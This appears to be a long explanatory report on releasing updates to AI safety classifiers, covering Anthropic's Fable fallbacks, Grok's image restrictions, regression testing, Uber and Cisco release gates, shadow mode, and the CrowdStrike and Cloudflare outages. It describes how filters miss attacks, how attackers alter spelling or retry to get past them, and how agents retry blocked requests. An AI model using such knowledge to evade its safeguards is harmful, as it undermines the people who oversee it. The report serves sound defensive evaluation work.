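The second assumption could fail if Anthropic adjusted another classifier at about the same time, or if users changed what they asked. Suppose other causes accounted for 5 points of the 17-point drop in Claude Code's fallbacks. Biology would then account for only 12 points, and its implied share of earlier fallbacks would drop from 20% to 14%. Requests that set off two classifiers also complicate the estimate, because they still fall back after one of the classifiers is fixed.

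A team watching only Claude.ai would have considered the update a great success, while a team building on the developer platform might reasonably have wondered whether it had received the update. These percentages do not show how many people benefited, because that also depends on how often each product fell back before the update. A 7% fall in a very common problem can help more people than a 67% fall in a rare one.

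The meaning of the 85% figure also changed. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. On September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it wrote that the new safeguards fired 85% less often than the launch version on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions match only if nearly all biology fallbacks came from harmless elementary questions, or if blocks on professional work fell by a similar amount. If harmless elementary questions caused 80% of biology fallbacks and nothing else improved, cutting those fallbacks by 85% would reduce the total by only 68%. That would just about fit the reported fall on Claude.ai, but only if biology had caused almost all fallbacks there.

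### September: how much of the 60% came from allowing more?

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed the 85% cut among the improvements in Fable 5.1, but this was the same cut as in August. The new reduction was in cybersecurity. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities.

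Anthropic did not publish how much of the reduction came from this permission, so the published figure doesn't show how much the classifier improved, if at all. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones 40 times over the same work. If 15 of the original 100 interventions stopped vulnerability searches that Anthropic now allows, better classification removed 45 of the other 85, or 53%. If 30 did, better classification removed 30 of the other 70, or 43%. If 60 did, the classifier became no more accurate.

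Part of the 60% gain may also have only returned programmers to where they were in June, before the July classifier began flagging more routine coding. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may mean the July version. A comparison with the launch version would show how much of the gain was new.

The measured effect also depends on whether interventions or sessions are counted. Claude Code can work on a task for a long time, so one session may contain many interventions. An update that removed nine out of ten interventions from a few badly affected sessions could produce a large average fall in interventions, even if most of the sessions that were interrupted before would still be interrupted.

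Anthropic had commercial reasons to act. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. Two outside organisations tested the cybersecurity safeguards for Anthropic, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is reassuring about the worst failures. But the announcement does not compare the share of harmful requests that the old and new safeguards caught, so it is unclear how many more harmful requests, if any, get through as a result of the 60% change.

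### Why the same edit has different effects

In the August figures, the mix of requests each product receives explains much of the difference between products. Users' professions also matter within a single product. A family doctor who asked Fable 5 about lab results gained a lot in August, while a virologist on the same subscription gained almost nothing. Language may have a similar effect, since a classifier can only learn the harmless phrasings that its training data cover. Anthropic published no breakdown by language, so the maker of a Thai or Swahili health app could not assume that its users would see a reduction close to 85%.

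A product also adds text that the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safeguards check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, search results and content from connected services. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a research institute funded by the Gates Foundation, reported in June that nearly every Claude Code session on his account fell back to another model on the first turn, even when he typed only "hello!". He concluded that the classifier was reacting to Claude Code's standing instructions and the names of his connected tools, according to *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells code review. One tool's name included "global burden of disease". This is one user's diagnosis, but it is consistent with Anthropic's account of what the safeguards read.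 Two products can therefore have different false positive rates even if their users type identical words.

The consequences of a block can matter more than how often blocks occur. In Claude's own apps, the safeguards normally send a blocked request to an Opus model and display a notice. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one false alarm can leave the user with a weaker model for the rest of a long chat. Switching back may not help, because the message that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation and can trigger it again.

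Developers on the Claude Platform get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally signals success, and a stop reason that the developer's program has to recognise. A program that checks only the status code could pass an empty answer to the next step. In the June test of school questions, which ran Claude Code from a script, each block returned an error. According to the test's write-up, one such error in a team of cooperating agents can halt the whole job.

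On most benchmarks in Anthropic's own results, an Opus model finished any task on which the safeguards intervened. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on those tasks. The same kind of false alarm might lower the quality of one answer in a chat but destroy an hour of work in an automated task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers also could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus.

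What happens to a flagged request can change while the classifier stays the same. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that could fall back to another model. A later version of the page, which also covers Fable 5.2, says the safeguards block these requests outright. Anthropic also charges for some biology requests that it blocks before any output appears, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage, so a false alarm can cost a medical developer slightly more than a security developer.

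Opus has its own safeguards, so a request that Fable 5's filter rejects can be refused again when it falls back to Opus. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a final refusal in a fallback chain means that every model in the chain refused. Loosening the first filter does little for requests that a later filter still blocks.

How much a chain of filters blocks depends on how much the filters overlap. Adiniaev and colleagues also put their 500 health questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95, including only 25 of the 243 that Fable 5 had diverted. A product that tried Fable 5 first and then Gemini would have lost only those 25 questions, or 5%. A product that required both systems to accept a question would have lost 313, or about 63%. These totals only illustrate the principle, because a Gemini refusal is a different event from a Fable 5 fallback. If Anthropic had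 then removed every Fable 5 fallback, the product that needed both to accept would still have lost 95 questions, about 70% fewer than before.

### When a fix misses some products

A change can also fail to reach products that need it. The August biology classifier went live on Claude's own apps and the Claude Platform on August 6. Anthropic's help page listed Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and the version of the Claude Platform on AWS as "to follow", and still did after the release of Fable 5.2. Until the new classifier arrived, a hospital using Fable 5 through one of those services would have kept the older filter and its false alarms. That delay would be a nuisance, but a similar delay is much worse when the change is meant to stop serious harm.

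In January 2026, X, Elon Musk's social network, faced widespread condemnation because people were using its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. On January 9, Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The restriction was supposed to make misuse easier to trace, since subscribers have payment details on file. Experts, regulators and victims told Fortune (2026) that it did not solve the problem.

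The restriction also covered little of the service. The standalone Grok app still produced images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On X, the restriction blocked only requests that people without a subscription made in public replies to Grok. They could still edit images through the desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the app, as Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed.

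X announced broader restrictions on January 14, as Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block all users from generating such images, through the Grok account and through Grok in X, in places where they are illegal. According to TechSpot, the UK was one of those places. Whether a request was blocked now depended on the user's location as well as the product.

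| Way to reach Grok's image tools | After January 9 | After January 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies to the Grok account on X | Paying subscribers only | Ban announced on edits showing real people in revealing clothing; generation of such images blocked where illegal |
| Grok elsewhere in X | Free users could still edit images | Generation of such images blocked where illegal |
| Standalone Grok app and website | Free users could still make images | Not mentioned in X's announcement |

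The last row was the largest gap. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, could still upload a photograph of a person to Grok's own website and get back an image of them in a bikini. Journalists got similar results when they tested the standalone app and site, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*. Matthews (2026) reported that on January 15 staff at The Verge could still edit pictures of real people, although some other users said the tool now refused their requests.

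There were probably two kinds of failure. The new restriction seems not to have covered the standalone products, which an operator can fix by extending it to every route into the image tool. If any forbidden edits still got through on X, the restriction was also unreliable there, and fixing that requires a better filter.

Edits made outside public replies did not appear in X's public feed, so counting abusive images in the feed would have revealed little about the first gap. The January 9 restriction could therefore make the problem less visible on X while people kept producing the same images elsewhere.

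## Testing a change before release

An operator needs to find uneven effects like these before a release, and an average score across all products can hide them. If the old and new versions each flag 10 of the same 10,000 harmless prompts, with no overlap, the false positive rate stays at 0.1% even though 20 decisions change.

Those flips may all fall in one product. Suppose a medical app supplied 500 of the 10,000 prompts. If the old version blocked none of them and all ten prompts the new version flags come from the app, the app's false positive rate rises from zero to 2%. If all 20 flips are in the app, its rate is 2% before and after, but the new version blocks ten requests that the old one allowed.

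### Counting flips

The simplest measure of the size of a change is the disagreement rate:

D = Pr[old decision differs from new decision]

The operator estimates D as the share of test prompts on which the two versions decide differently. In the example, this is 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend the same statistic for updates to whole AI systems, where the possible outcomes include answering, abstaining and passing a request to a human. If a guardrail starts sending requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, D rises even though the guardrail flags the same requests as before.

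D requires no labels, so an operator can calculate it separately for every product on ordinary traffic. Only the flips need labels, to separate corrections from regressions. An average score registers just the difference between the two:

change in error rate = (regressions − corrections) / prompts tested

With 500 regressions and 510 corrections, the average barely changes. Abbas and colleagues note that D also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If two versions both mask an answer, they count as agreeing, even if one hides a phone number and the other hides half the text.

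Some flips may be noise, because a classifier's output can vary from run to run on the same input. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An operator can do the same by running the old guardrail twice on the same inputs and treating the rate of flips between the two runs as the minimum that any comparison will show.

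High agreement can also be falsely reassuring when a filter handles many requests. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, had AI models moderate 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and varied how much of Bluesky's policy they put in the prompt. Between 95% and 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same, which is a D of 4% to 5%, or 40,000 to 50,000 flips in a million requests. Live traffic would probably produce fewer, because the test posts included far more harmful and borderline material than live traffic usually does.

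### Better classifiers still cause regressions

When a new model gets a test item wrong that the old model got right, researchers call it a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of test items where this happens. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) measured it for text classifiers. In one test, moving a classifier that spots duplicate questions to a larger language model raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of the items went from right to wrong. About 3.17% must have gone from wrong to right, so roughly 6% of the decisions changed.

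Even retraining the same model from a different random starting point caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items across four tasks, while average accuracy changed by less than one point. An operator who retrains a guardrail on almost identical data should therefore expect some regressions. These regressions may also be unevenly distributed across posts about different social groups. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that moderation models disagreed even on posts that people found obvious, and disagreed more about posts targeting some social groups than others.

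Recent work on other classifiers supports this. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) tested whether trivial edits, such as extra spaces or a typing error, changed a classifier's verdict. It compared successive versions of a classifier only on examples that both had classified correctly before the edit. Across 81 comparisons, it found 16 regressions, 11 serious enough to block a release under its rules. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a space was added fell from 69% to 45%. This case is extreme because the old version was a weak model. Still, a guardrail team that looked only at accuracy would have approved the update, even though attackers often alter spacing and spelling to get past filters.

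Adding a category creates a different risk: the filter can assign items to the new category that belong in an old one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) reports an image-recognition test in which expanding the list of categories caused negative flips on 9.15% of the old categories' images. A training method that protects the old categories reduced this to about 6%. The variant with the fewest flips raised the overall error rate from 32.9% to 34.1%, but another variant reduced flips almost as much without that increase. Xie and colleagues also reduced negative flips, either by training the new model to imitate the old one or by combining the votes of five models, but neither method came close to eliminating them.

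An operator can't reliably predict which items will flip. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested signals such as the new model's confidence on updates to general language models, and found that the best signal depended on the task and the update. They also tried sending the 10% of requests judged most at risk from the update back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old model got some of those requests wrong. Running both versions on real examples from each product is a safer basis for a decision.

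### Which examples to test

A shared guardrail needs three kinds of test set. Fixed clear cases, such as a plain request for a bomb recipe or a question about homework, reveal a badly broken release and give every version the same minimum to meet. Difficult boundary cases show how the change affects which requests are allowed or blocked. Samples of live traffic from each dependent product show how often its users will notice the change.

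Majumdar and colleagues' results illustrate why testing on clear cases is not enough. None of the models they report on flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and charities. But on 1,000 random posts, more than half of the flags from one model, Gemma 4, were wrong. Its reported precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 2.6% on those posts.

The weakness of random samples is that they contain few harmful items. Only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts broke the rules, so any estimate of recall rests on 27 posts. To find more, the researchers took the 1,000 unmoderated posts that were closest in meaning to posts Bluesky had already moderated. About 35% of these broke the rules. An operator could search each product's traffic the same way for boundary cases that the current guardrail misses.

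The operator needs to draw a separate live sample from each product. If it draws one sample in proportion to traffic, the largest product will dominate and a small one may contribute only a handful of prompts. Each sample should also include any standing instructions and connected files that the filter reads. An operator who retrains the filter on last month's complaints needs to test it on other examples, because it may have learned those complaints without improving on similar ones.

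### Release gates at Uber

Uber's Persona Guardrail uses all three kinds of test set (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, *Persona Guardrail*, October 2026). One classifier serves many customer-facing AI agents. For each message to an agent, it reads that agent's policy, which lists what users may ask and what the agent may answer. The agents also share a central blocklist of known attacks.

To change a policy, the team edits a copy and leaves the live version alone. The edited copy, or candidate, must meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and latency on each of three test sets: a "golden" set of clear cases, a set of attacks and boundary cases, and a sample of production traffic. A good result on ordinary traffic therefore cannot make up for failures on clear cases. An independent human reviewer must also approve the candidate before it can control live traffic. If it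 fails at any stage, the existing policy stays in force.

The team tests a change on a separate set of examples from those that prompted it, and doesn't split near-duplicates or messages from the same attack campaign between the two sets. For live messages without labels, a stronger AI model judges whether the policy permits each one, without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both can make the same mistake.

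Pal and colleagues tested the guardrail on a public benchmark with four example agents. A generic classifier that had only a short description of each agent reached 85.7% accuracy. With a refined list of permitted requests, accuracy rose to 95.9%, and the share of forbidden messages that got through fell from 25.0% to 4.7%. The false positive rate hardly changed, but the average concealed large differences between agents:

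| Agent | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|
| Travel | 0.8% |
| Workspace | 3.1% |
| Slack | 4.0% |
| Banking | 6.4% |
| Average | 3.6% |

This version would pass if the operator's only rule were a 4% limit on the average false positive rate, even though the banking agent blocks harmless messages at eight times the travel agent's rate. Adding a list of forbidden requests to the refined policy reduced the share of forbidden messages that got through to 2.0%, but it more than doubled the average false positive rate, to 8.2%. The operator therefore needs to test any addition to a central blocklist against every agent, even when each agent's own policy stays the same.

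Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the guardrail blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and allows less than 2% of forbidden ones across various agents. They don't publish the thresholds or say how many candidates failed a gate, so it is unclear how much the gates contributed to these results.

### How many prompts a test needs

Pal and colleagues also refined the policies a second time. The third version let through fewer forbidden messages than the second, but its false positive rate was higher, at 3.9% compared with 2.7%. They had tested each version on a different third of the benchmark. The third version wrongly blocked roughly 13 harmless messages and the second roughly 9, each out of about 335, and chance could easily explain that difference.

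Production guardrails usually have much lower false positive rates, which makes a rise even harder to detect. If an operator tests the two versions on separate random samples, the number of harmless prompts needed for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new false positive rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 prompts per version, or 47,000 in all. On average, the old version would flag 24 of its prompts and the new one 47.

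Scoring the same prompts with both versions usually requires fewer. Both then face the same easy and difficult cases, and only flips affect the comparison. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this design, which for yes-or-no decisions becomes

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

where d is the difference between the two rates. The saving depends on how many of the old flags the new version keeps. In the table, the false positive rate always rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

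| Old flags that the new version keeps | D | Harmless prompts needed, each scored twice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | about 7,800 |
| Half | 0.2% | about 15,700 |
| None | 0.3% | about 23,500 |

Even in the last row, the operator has to collect only half as many prompts as with separate samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already recommended comparing language models question by question. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, doing so reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns that, with three of five common formulas and calculators, applying a standard correction for pairing to the result for separate samples gives only about half the number needed.

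Small products may never supply enough data. A product with 200 harmless requests a day would take nearly four months to collect 23,500, and by then the operator may have released another version. The calculation also assumes that prompts are independent. If one customer sends 50 versions of the same question, those versions provide much less information than 50 questions from different people.

A test that finds no significant rise in false positives is weak evidence that a change is safe if the sample is small. Suppose the new version blocks none of a product's 500 harmless test prompts. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate is 3 / 500, or 0.6%, which is six times a target of 0.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false blocks. The operator should decide in advance how large a rise is acceptable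 and check whether the data can rule out a larger one.

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, runs its main tests on pooled data. It marks any group with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts as "insufficient sample" and reports a range of uncertainty for that group but no verdict. This rule is sensible, and a guardrail operator could likewise pool similar products, such as several small tutoring apps, and label their individual results inconclusive. Pooled results, like any average, can hide a problem in one product, so the operator should still read every flip from each small product.

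### Wrong labels can swamp rare errors

Large samples do not help if too many labels are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 prompts labelled harmless are harmful, an error rate of 0.5%. The old and new versions of the filter each flag ten truly harmless prompts, but the old version catches 30 of the mislabelled prompts and the new version catches 45. The new version is better, yet its measured false positive rate rises from 0.40% to 0.55%. To measure a false positive rate near 0.1%, label errors have to be much rarer than 1 in 1,000.

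AI judges cause the same problem. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts for a judge's own mistakes with a formula equivalent to

observed error rate = f + (t − f) × true error rate

where t is the share of real errors that the judge recognises and f is the share of correct decisions that it wrongly marks as errors. If t is 90% and f is 1%, a doubling of the guardrail's true error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% moves the observed rate only from 1.09% to 1.18%.

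Testing both versions on the same prompts makes labeling errors manageable, because a wrong label can affect the comparison only where the versions make different decisions. In the example where the versions disagree on 20 of 10,000 prompts, several people can review all 20 carefully. They would still need other checks to find errors that both versions make.

But the flips may be the hardest items to label. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail classifier, found that a substantial share of the classifier's apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of images that models get wrong, have incorrect labels. But another difficult set, ImageNet-A, had no more label errors than ordinary ImageNet. An operator who builds a boundary set from past failures should have people recheck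 each label before using the set in a gate.

Reviewers also have to agree on whether they are labelling the user's request or the model's response. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined disagreements over ToxicChat, a collection of real chat logs, and attributed them partly to labels that describe the user's intent while the guardrail evaluates the response. For example, a jailbreak attempt is a harmful request even when the model refuses and its response is harmless.

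### A veto or a limit for each product

There is a good argument for blocking a release if it makes even one product worse. The product's owner did not ask for the change, and its users gain nothing from improvements elsewhere. Fewer false alarms in a coding tool, for example, do not help a clinic whose patients can no longer discuss their medication. Abbas and colleagues make a related argument that severe failures should stay within a fixed limit for each affected group as well as on average.

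But a strict veto would block most updates to the filter. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that almost any retraining makes some items worse. Even if a veto required statistical evidence, chance would often trigger one. With 50 products and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each independent test, a release that harms no product would face at least one veto 92% of the time. A stricter test reduces false alarms but needs more data, which small products don't have. When one product vetoes a release, every other product keeps the old version's mistakes and stays vulnerable to any known jailbreak that the new version would have stopped.

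Cautious releases can worsen results even without a veto. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared policies for updating models on 13 streams of changing data. When retraining took few resources, removing the trial stage before full release, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. But the paper's measure counts every error equally, so it would not reveal a serious loss in one small product.

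Per-product limits are a compromise. Each owner agrees in advance how much worse the false positive rate and recall may get, and the operator blocks the release only if a product exceeds its limit. Xie and colleagues made a similar move when they found a constraint of zero negative flips too difficult to guarantee in training, and replaced it with a fixed maximum. Suppose three products with equal traffic have these false positive rates:

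| Product | Old version | New version | Agreed limit | Under a veto | Under limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | 0.90% | 0.30% | 1.00% | Accepts | Passes |
| Bank assistant | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.15% | Blocks | Passes |
| Clinic chat | 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.30% | Blocks | Fails |
| Average | 0.40% | 0.34% | | | |

The average favours the release even though the clinic's rate triples. A veto treats the bank's tiny increase the same as the clinic's large one, while the limits flag only the clinic's. A few failures can still justify an absolute block, such as when the filter starts allowing a clear request for child sexual abuse material that it previously blocked. Hossain and colleagues' tool similarly separates failures that stop a release from those that only produce a warning.

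Limits on how far error rates can rise have to be measured from a fixed starting point as well as from the previous version. If a product's limit allows a rise of 0.02 percentage points in each release, ten releases can take its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3% without any release exceeding the limit.

In cases like the clinic's, the operator could make a temporary exception, releasing the new version to the other two products and leaving the clinic on the old one for 30 days while it fixes the problem. This works well if the new version mainly reduces false positives. If the new version closes a dangerous gap, the old one leaves the clinic exposed, and the operator may do better to move the clinic to the new version and temporarily accept a false positive rate above its limit. Either exception needs an end date. Without one, the clinic may be left with an outdated filter or with more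 false positives than its owner agreed to.

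## Rolling out a change and reversing it

A change can pass every test and still go wrong in use, because no test set contains everything people will send. Operators therefore release changes gradually and make sure they can reverse them. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this for its guardrails.

### Cisco's release process

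Cisco deploys each new version of a guardrail next to the one customers are already using, which it never edits. A routing program sends each customer's requests to one version or the other. The new version affects nobody until Cisco sends traffic to it, and to reverse the change, Cisco sends the traffic back to the old version.

Rolling out a new classifier, or new logic for combining detectors, takes several days to weeks. Engineers put the new version in a test environment alongside the current one and run it on a large store of prompts. The classifier's owners and a threat intelligence team then review the differences between the two versions. If they find a systematic error, they can correct it with a hand-written rule instead of retraining the classifier.

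Once the remaining errors are acceptable, Cisco runs the new version in shadow mode. The new version processes live traffic and Cisco records its decisions, but the old version still determines what gets blocked. Cisco checks how the false positive rate, the recall and the share of flagged requests have changed, then moves customers over gradually. When Cisco has no access to a customer's prompts, it uses synthetic or previously captured ones. A hospital that keeps its prompts private may therefore get a less informative test, even though its traffic is probably unusual.

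Hand-written rules go through a faster process. Cisco writes them in YARA, a pattern-matching language originally designed to identify malware. Engineers scan all stored prompts with the old and new rules and inspect the differences. They then test the complete guardrail, reusing the classifiers' stored scores to save time and computing, and release the rules gradually. Shadow mode is optional. Swanda and colleagues argue that the shorter process is justified because a rule's effect on what gets flagged is easier to predict than a classifier's.

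The paper describes a design and gives little evidence of results. It says production use "has validated the platform's effectiveness", but doesn't report how many releases Cisco reversed, how many errors shadow mode caught or how quickly a new attack led to a rule. The process is sensible, but without those figures nobody outside Cisco can tell which stages are worth the delay they add.

### What shadow mode misses

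AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced a similar feature, detect mode, which lets customers preview what their policies would catch. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a repost of an article by AWS staff, recommends trying detect mode on live traffic before turning on blocking or masking.

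Cisco's shadow mode automatically keeps the old version in force, but Amazon's detect mode doesn't. A customer who switches its only guardrail to detect mode has no filter in force during the trial. To test a change safely, the customer would have to keep the old version blocking and send a copy of the traffic to the new one. Amazon's numbered versions, which are fixed copies of a guardrail's settings, make this possible, but the customer would pay for both checks.

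Google's guardrail service, Model Armor, has an inspect-only mode. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, this is the default when a team turns on project-wide protection from the command line. A team that overlooks the setting could believe it is blocking harmful requests when it is only inspecting them.

Even a well-run shadow test cannot show how people react to being blocked. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* tells developers whose prompt was blocked to modify it and try again. A harmless user might succeed on the second attempt or give up after the fifth, and the shadow log would look the same. Attackers also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. A shadow test in which the filter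 caught 90% of individual attempts would therefore greatly overstate how well it stops attackers who retry.

AI agents can retry blocked requests without a person noticing, and without limits, one false alarm might lead to hundreds of requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one way to limit retries in the coding agent Codex. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer alternative or ask the user, and it is stopped if the denials continue.

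A block can also change the rest of a conversation. In the AWS staff's example, a customer asks a chatbot about bananas, a forbidden topic, gets a refusal and then asks to book a flight. The guardrail rereads the entire conversation at every turn, so it blocks the second question too. Shadow mode would record both flags, but it wouldn't show whether a blocked customer would start a new chat or leave. In the shadow test, the customer gets an answer about bananas and may ask more about them, which wouldn't happen if the guardrail had blocked the first question. Only the first flag in each conversation reliably predicts what will happen after release.

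Some flags can affect a customer's whole account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. If a new classifier feeds into such a system, its false alarms could lock out paying customers. A test that records flags without acting on them would not reveal these lockouts.

Operators can learn about these reactions only by letting the new version block some real traffic. They can apply it to a small random share of users in each product and compare those users' retries, abandoned conversations and complaints with everyone else's.

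### Two outages in shared protective software

Computer security companies have long protected many customers with the same software, and two of them have published detailed accounts of updates that went badly wrong.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the software went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Small files describing suspicious behaviour did not go through these stages. On July 19, 2024, one such file instructed the software to check a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. The software crashed Windows by trying to read a value that did not exist.

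The mismatch had been there since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier updates had worked because they, like the company's automated tests, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to look it up. The program that validated new files assumed that all 21 inputs existed. Months of successful updates had given CrowdStrike confidence in the system, although nobody had tested whether it could read the 21st input.

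CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). It took until about July 29 to get roughly 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors back online. The company added the missing checks on the number of inputs and began testing every new file, not just the first of its type. It also began releasing files in stages, with a waiting period after each stage, and gave customers more control over when and where new files are installed.

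Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025 began with a faulty update to a bot classifier. The company carries traffic for many websites and scores each request so that its customers can decide which bots to block. The classifier relies on a list of features, the traits it uses to recognise a bot, which Cloudflare's systems regenerate every five minutes. A change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates. The list normally had about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the traffic-routing software's limit of 200, and that software failed. ThousandEyes (2025) lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. According to Cloudflare (2025), most traffic was flowing normally again about three hours after the trouble began, once engineers had restored an older file.

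Cloudflare had been rolling out the database change gradually, but this did not contain the fault, because every bad file went to the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the problem harder to diagnose, because updated parts of the database produced bad files while the rest produced good ones, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. The operator of a guardrail could face the same problem if another team gradually updates a database or backbone model that the guardrail depends on.

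The effects also varied between customers. Those on Cloudflare's newer routing software got error pages. On the older software, every request received a bot score of zero. Sites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real visitors too, while sites that ignored the scores were unaffected.

Cloudflare did not check that the file was usable before the software loaded it, and did not release the file in stages. The company acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that it released software in stages but sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds. By May 2026, it had introduced gradual configuration releases with automatic rollback, and its software now keeps the old file if it cannot read the new one. Cloudflare itself predicts that the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic, which is plausible. However, an outage in February 2026 started with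 automation that the company had added as part of the same repair programme (Cloudflare, 2026).

### How far the comparison holds

The strongest similarity is that both companies treated frequent updates as data and gave them fewer checks than software. Operators of AI guardrails could easily make the same mistake with blocklists, thresholds and written policies, because they can edit these in seconds without touching any code.

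But both companies' software crashed, and crashes are easy to notice. Cloudflare's first automated test detected its problem within minutes. A faulty guardrail update may leave every product running while it blocks the wrong people, as happened to the Cloudflare customers whose visitors all scored zero. An operator that monitors only error messages and response times would miss this, so it also needs to monitor flags and complaints for each product.

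Smaller errors take longer to find. Suppose a staged rollout begins with 10,000 harmless requests a day on the new version, and the false positive rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Even with plenty of traffic on the old version for comparison, the operator would need about 15,700 requests on the new one for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That would take more than a day and a half, while a fault that blocked every request would be obvious within minutes. An operator that widens the release every hour therefore has time to catch crashes between steps, but not this kind of error.

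A new version of a guardrail is better released first to a small share of traffic from every product than to employees or free users. Cloudflare starts with its own employees and then moves to free users, which makes sense if the main danger is a crash, but these groups may never ask the questions that a clinic's patients do. Small products will need to stay in the first stage longer.

AI guardrails are easier to repair in one respect. The operator of a hosted guardrail can change the version on its own servers, while CrowdStrike's file had crashed computers that belonged to its customers. The two outages show how much damage one bad update can do when nothing limits its spread, but they are weak evidence of how often updates fail. Cloudflare produced nearly 300 feature files a day, and most did no harm.

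### When going back is unsafe

Rolling back a bad release may bring back a gap that the release was meant to close. Anthropic's July 2026 classifier caused more false alarms for programmers, but restoring its predecessor would have reopened the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension. By the time an operator wants to roll back, attackers may know about the gap, perhaps because the operator announced the fix.

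There are safer options than restoring the old version everywhere. The operator can roll back only the products that the new version disrupts, or restore the old classifier and add a hand-written rule that covers the known gap. Cisco's separation of rules from classifiers would make the second option fairly easy, but the operator should test the combination before releasing the new version.

An old version may also no longer work as it once did. If the operator replaced the backbone model in the same release, restoring only the guardrail would apply the old threshold to a model it was not set for, so the operator has to restore both together.

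Restoring the old version doesn't undo everything the bad version did. If its false alarms led to account restrictions, somebody has to lift them, and users already have the harmful answers it let through. Recovery can also cause new problems. After Cloudflare restored its old file, a backlog of login attempts, combined with retries, overloaded its customer dashboard for almost an hour. An AI service could have a similar surge when waiting agents all resume work.

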